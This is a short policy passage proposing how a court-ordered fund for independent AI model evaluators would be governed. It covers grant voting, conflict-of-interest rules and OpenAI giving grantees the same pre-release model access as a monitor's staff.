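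The AG should have no vote on grants. Otherwise an evaluator might hesitate to publish a finding that weakened the state's case, and OpenAI's lawyers would make that argument in court. Independent reviewers could score proposals, and the board could publish the scores along with its reasons for departing from them. Anyone who had worked for a frontier developer or the AG's office in the previous two years should be ineligible for the board. Former employees should still be eligible for grants, because many of the best evaluators have worked at the companies they now study.

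Even with grants from a well-run fund, evaluators would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models and face the pressure METR has described to stay on good terms with them. The judgment should therefore require OpenAI to give the fund's grantees the same access as the monitor's staff, under the same confidentiality rules. It should also let the monitor settle disputes over redactions.
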